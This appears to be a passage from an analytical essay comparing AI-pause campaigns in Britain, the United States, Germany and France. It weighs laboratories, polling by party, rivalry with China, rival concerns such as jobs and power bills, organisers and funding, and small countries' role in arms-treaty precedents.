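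### Laboratories and national income

An AI company's headquarters is an obvious place to protest. Joseph Miller considers Britain especially promising because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, OpenAI and Anthropic have large offices there, and hundreds of AI safety researchers live nearby. London has hosted PauseAI's largest protests, while those in Germany, which has no frontier laboratory, have been small.

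San Francisco does not have the largest crowds, though by this reasoning it should. This may be because people there who understand the technology are more likely than anyone else to work for an AI company, to have friends who do, or to depend on donors who have invested in one. That would fit Holly Elmore's complaint that effective altruists stay away, but nobody has surveyed them, so it remains a guess. Distance may be a simpler reason. A marcher in London can go from DeepMind to Downing Street in one morning, whereas the American laboratories and government are on opposite coasts.

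Laboratories also bring money, and a government can be expected to resist a pause more strongly the more it stands to lose. The United States has the most at stake, and its president opposes robust regulation. Britain has a smaller stake, much of which belongs to a Californian company, and its prime minister wants international rules but no halt. Germany does not fit this pattern. It has no frontier laboratory and so should lose little from a pause, yet it joined France in pressing for a delay to parts of the AI Act.

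The German government evidently cares about what its manufacturers can do with AI, whoever builds it. Countries without AI laboratories can have such hopes too. Da Rui and Fournes add that these hopes grow with use, and that the more a state's public services depend on the companies' systems, the harder it is for the state to restrain those companies. If they are right, ministries that adopt AI quickly are making it harder for themselves to pause later.

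France's interest in a pause is less clear than Emmanuel Macron's speeches imply. Mistral trails the leading American developers, so a pause that stopped only the most advanced companies would give it time to catch up. A French government that cared only about market share could support such a pause, though one with a low threshold, like the one PauseAI proposed in 2024, might well stop Mistral too. Macron treated caution as a threat to French ambitions, which suggests that he wanted a French company at the frontier more than he wanted to hold back its competitors.

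### Parties and China

In a two-party system, a cause that becomes identified with one party can lose support in the other, and this has started to happen in the United States. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about AI causing the end of humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Three years of open letters, protests and resignations made liberals much more worried but left the share of worried conservatives almost unchanged.

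The parties also moved apart on the pace of development. Around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, AP-NORC put the figures at 76% and 54%. The gap grew from five points to 22, though part of the change may come from differences in the two pollsters' methods. When YouGov asked on 18 to 21 September how serious the risks are, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans answered "very serious" (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Donald Trump had called the danger a hoax a few days earlier. Some Republicans may have followed him, but a majority still told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

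Neither party has gained much from the subject. Labow reports that 23% of Americans trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% think neither party would do a good job. A politician could therefore win over voters who trust neither party on the issue. The split also means that a Democrat who ignores the Sanders bill probably loses nothing.

British support still crosses party lines, and the parties' leaders have not taken opposing positions, though they still could. If Burnham makes the Manchester Compact his signature policy, the Conservatives will have a reason to criticise it that they did not have when he opposed Sobel's bill.

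Rivalry with China should hurt the campaign most in the United States, which is ahead of China. American officials cite the rivalry constantly, and Trump has rejected a slowdown because he says it would give China an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Voters are much less interested in it. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important aim for the government, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. In December 2025, *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) found that eight in ten registered voters favoured careful development and two in ten favoured moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

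Competition with China explains American policy better than it explains why few Americans attend the protests. It might also explain why a treaty sounds more natural in Britain than in the United States, although it doesn't account for France and Germany. Britain does not expect to win the AI race, so it would not be giving up a lead. The French and German governments do not expect to beat both the United States and China either, yet neither has taken up the campaigners' treaty.

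### Jobs, bills and books

Other complaints about AI could help the pause campaign by supplying recruits or hurt it by drawing angry people to other causes. The most common complaint is about jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to Ron Theusch, a lorry driver in rural Minnesota who imagines self-driving lorries running up and down the motorway day and night. PauseAI could probably get his signature, but it could not promise to save his job, because its proposal exempts narrow systems and companies could keep improving self-driving lorries.

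Electricity bills may be an even stronger rival concern. In the same March poll of 1,397 adults, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, and most of their reasons concerned power costs and water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). A Politico poll found much less opposition, with 37% for a local data centre and 28% against. But support dropped to 23% if the centre added $5 to a monthly bill and to 12% at $50, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. In the Politico poll, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% lost jobs.

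Americans who oppose a data centre can go to a council meeting or vote against it, and nearly everyone who voted against one in November 2026 won, while those who fear superintelligence can join two dozen others protesting outside OpenAI. Americans who dislike AI may well prefer the fight they can win, and this could be one reason so few of them protest over the risk of extinction. This explanation depends on American institutions as much as on American electricity prices, because Britons do not get to vote on individual buildings.

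In Britain, the complaint about AI with the best organised supporters has been copyright. In spring 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly sent a data bill back to the Commons because ministers would not protect writers and musicians from AI companies. The government won after promising reports on the subject, but concern about extinction has never delayed a British bill. Newspapers, publishers and record companies had money to lose and knew how to lobby. Britons are more worried about the job market than about their own jobs. Ipsos found that 56% expect AI to make the job market worse over the next few years, but only 22% think it likely to replace them in their own job within five years, against an average of 35% across the 32 countries surveyed. People who expect to keep their jobs might be freer to worry about extinction, though the survey did not test this.

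Competing complaints exist in all of these countries, so they explain less about why London's marches are bigger than about who marches with whom.

### Organisers, donors and luck

These explanations all come from studies of large movements, but the pause campaigns are tiny. In an average year between 1975 and 1989, protests over nuclear power drew about 1,700 participants per million Germans. PauseAI's two big London marches of 2026 drew about 19 per million Britons, even using the organisers' count for November. In campaigns this small, one person's habits can be mistaken for a national characteristic.

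One London protest was small because Miller was busy, and the Brussels conference took place because one volunteer offered to pay for it. A comparison of France and Germany might look quite different if Maxime Fournes, who built up PauseAI France, had been born in Germany.

Organisers also decide what politicians see. Da Rui and Fournes draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that politicians notice a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. The German group chose to show worthiness by approaching professors first. The French group can show commitment because its members pay. The British group has worked mostly on increasing its numbers. Irreplaceable's coalition in the United States could be far larger than any of them, but its partners want too many different things to look united. These differences came largely from organisers' decisions, and a different leader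 in the same country could have chosen differently.

Money explains less of the difference than one might expect. PauseAI US has a budget more than three times as large as PauseAI UK's, but both budgets are small relative to population, at $1.30 a year per thousand inhabitants in the United States and $1.90 in Britain.

Jacob Coxon's resignation came close to a natural experiment, since people in every country could read the same posts on the same day. Electoral systems, laboratories and relations with China did not change between the week before and the week after. PauseAI UK gained tens of thousands of contacts, while the rallies in Berlin and San Francisco stayed small. Research on the Chernobyl accident found something similar, with protest surging where a campaign was already under way. But preparation does not fully explain the difference, since PauseAI US had paid staff and local groups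 and was hardly worse prepared than PauseAI UK.

ControlAI could provide a cleaner test of why support differs between countries. It uses the same method in Britain, Germany, Canada and the United States, and about half of the undecided British politicians it met later signed its statement. If half of the German and American politicians who receive the same briefing also sign, Britain's long list of supporters mostly reflects an early start. If only a tenth sign, institutions or interests must be reducing support. The single German signature is little evidence so far, because ControlAI had barely begun there.

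Individual talent is a limited explanation for two reasons. First, capable organisers do not appear at random. Miller and ControlAI both emerged from London's unusually large community of AI safety researchers, which is there partly because DeepMind is. Second, organising skill does not explain why Trump rejects regulation or why Berlin wanted the AI Act delayed. Those decisions involve ministries, companies and rival powers, and a rally of 900 people instead of 90 would hardly affect them. Personal ability and chance best explain most differences in turnout, but they explain differences in policy poorly. There are too few countries to measure precisely how much each cause contributes.

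### Countries without leading laboratories

If the German government agreed to everything the campaign there asked of it, no frontier AI company would have to stop training models, and the danger campaigners fear would be almost as great as before. Sceptics therefore wonder whether success in such a country matters.

Campaigners answer that a country outside the race can convene a treaty. Da Rui and Fournes list what they think a pause requires: voters who reward leaders for signing, broad agreement among experts, enough governments willing to act that refusing becomes unattractive, a technical plan for enforcement, and people ready to exploit a sudden crisis. Voters and governments in middle-sized countries can contribute to most of these. Da Rui and Fournes also argue that the disadvantages of staying outside grow as more countries adopt rules. The version of the treaty proposed by Miller's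 group would also benefit middle-sized countries, because any sufficiently large group of them could veto the release of a superhuman system.

Smaller countries have sometimes helped bring about international arms treaties. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons and no prospect of any, proposed in 1958 that the United Nations act to stop their spread. The General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution unanimously in 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. But the United States and the Soviet Union already wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Canada had less success with the great powers in 1997, when it hosted the signing of a treaty against landmines. More than 100 countries signed, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined. That treaty still saved lives, because a country that clears its own mines is safer whatever its neighbours do. A domestic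 ban on superintelligence would offer little protection if a company built one elsewhere.

Some countries without frontier laboratories have more direct influence. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German company Zeiss supplies their optics. If the Netherlands and Germany stopped those exports, chipmakers could not easily expand their most advanced production. PauseAI began about an hour and a half's drive from ASML's headquarters, but its volunteers have spent far more time outside offices in London and San Francisco. An export ban would have serious drawbacks, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they have, and the Dutch government, which restricted sales to China at American urging, would have to be willing to anger the United States. It is still better than relying on convening alone, because a government that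 controls something others need is harder to ignore.

Britain has an AI laboratory, belongs to most of the relevant international forums and will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham can bring the United States and China together for talks, which no French or German campaigner has persuaded a government to attempt, but he can't give either country a reason to sign an agreement. American voters seem less attached to the race with China than their president is, so a president who wanted an agreement might find it popular. Burnham has less than a year until the Manchester summit and has yet to win over Trump, whereas Ireland had ten years to secure the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and both superpowers already agreed with it.
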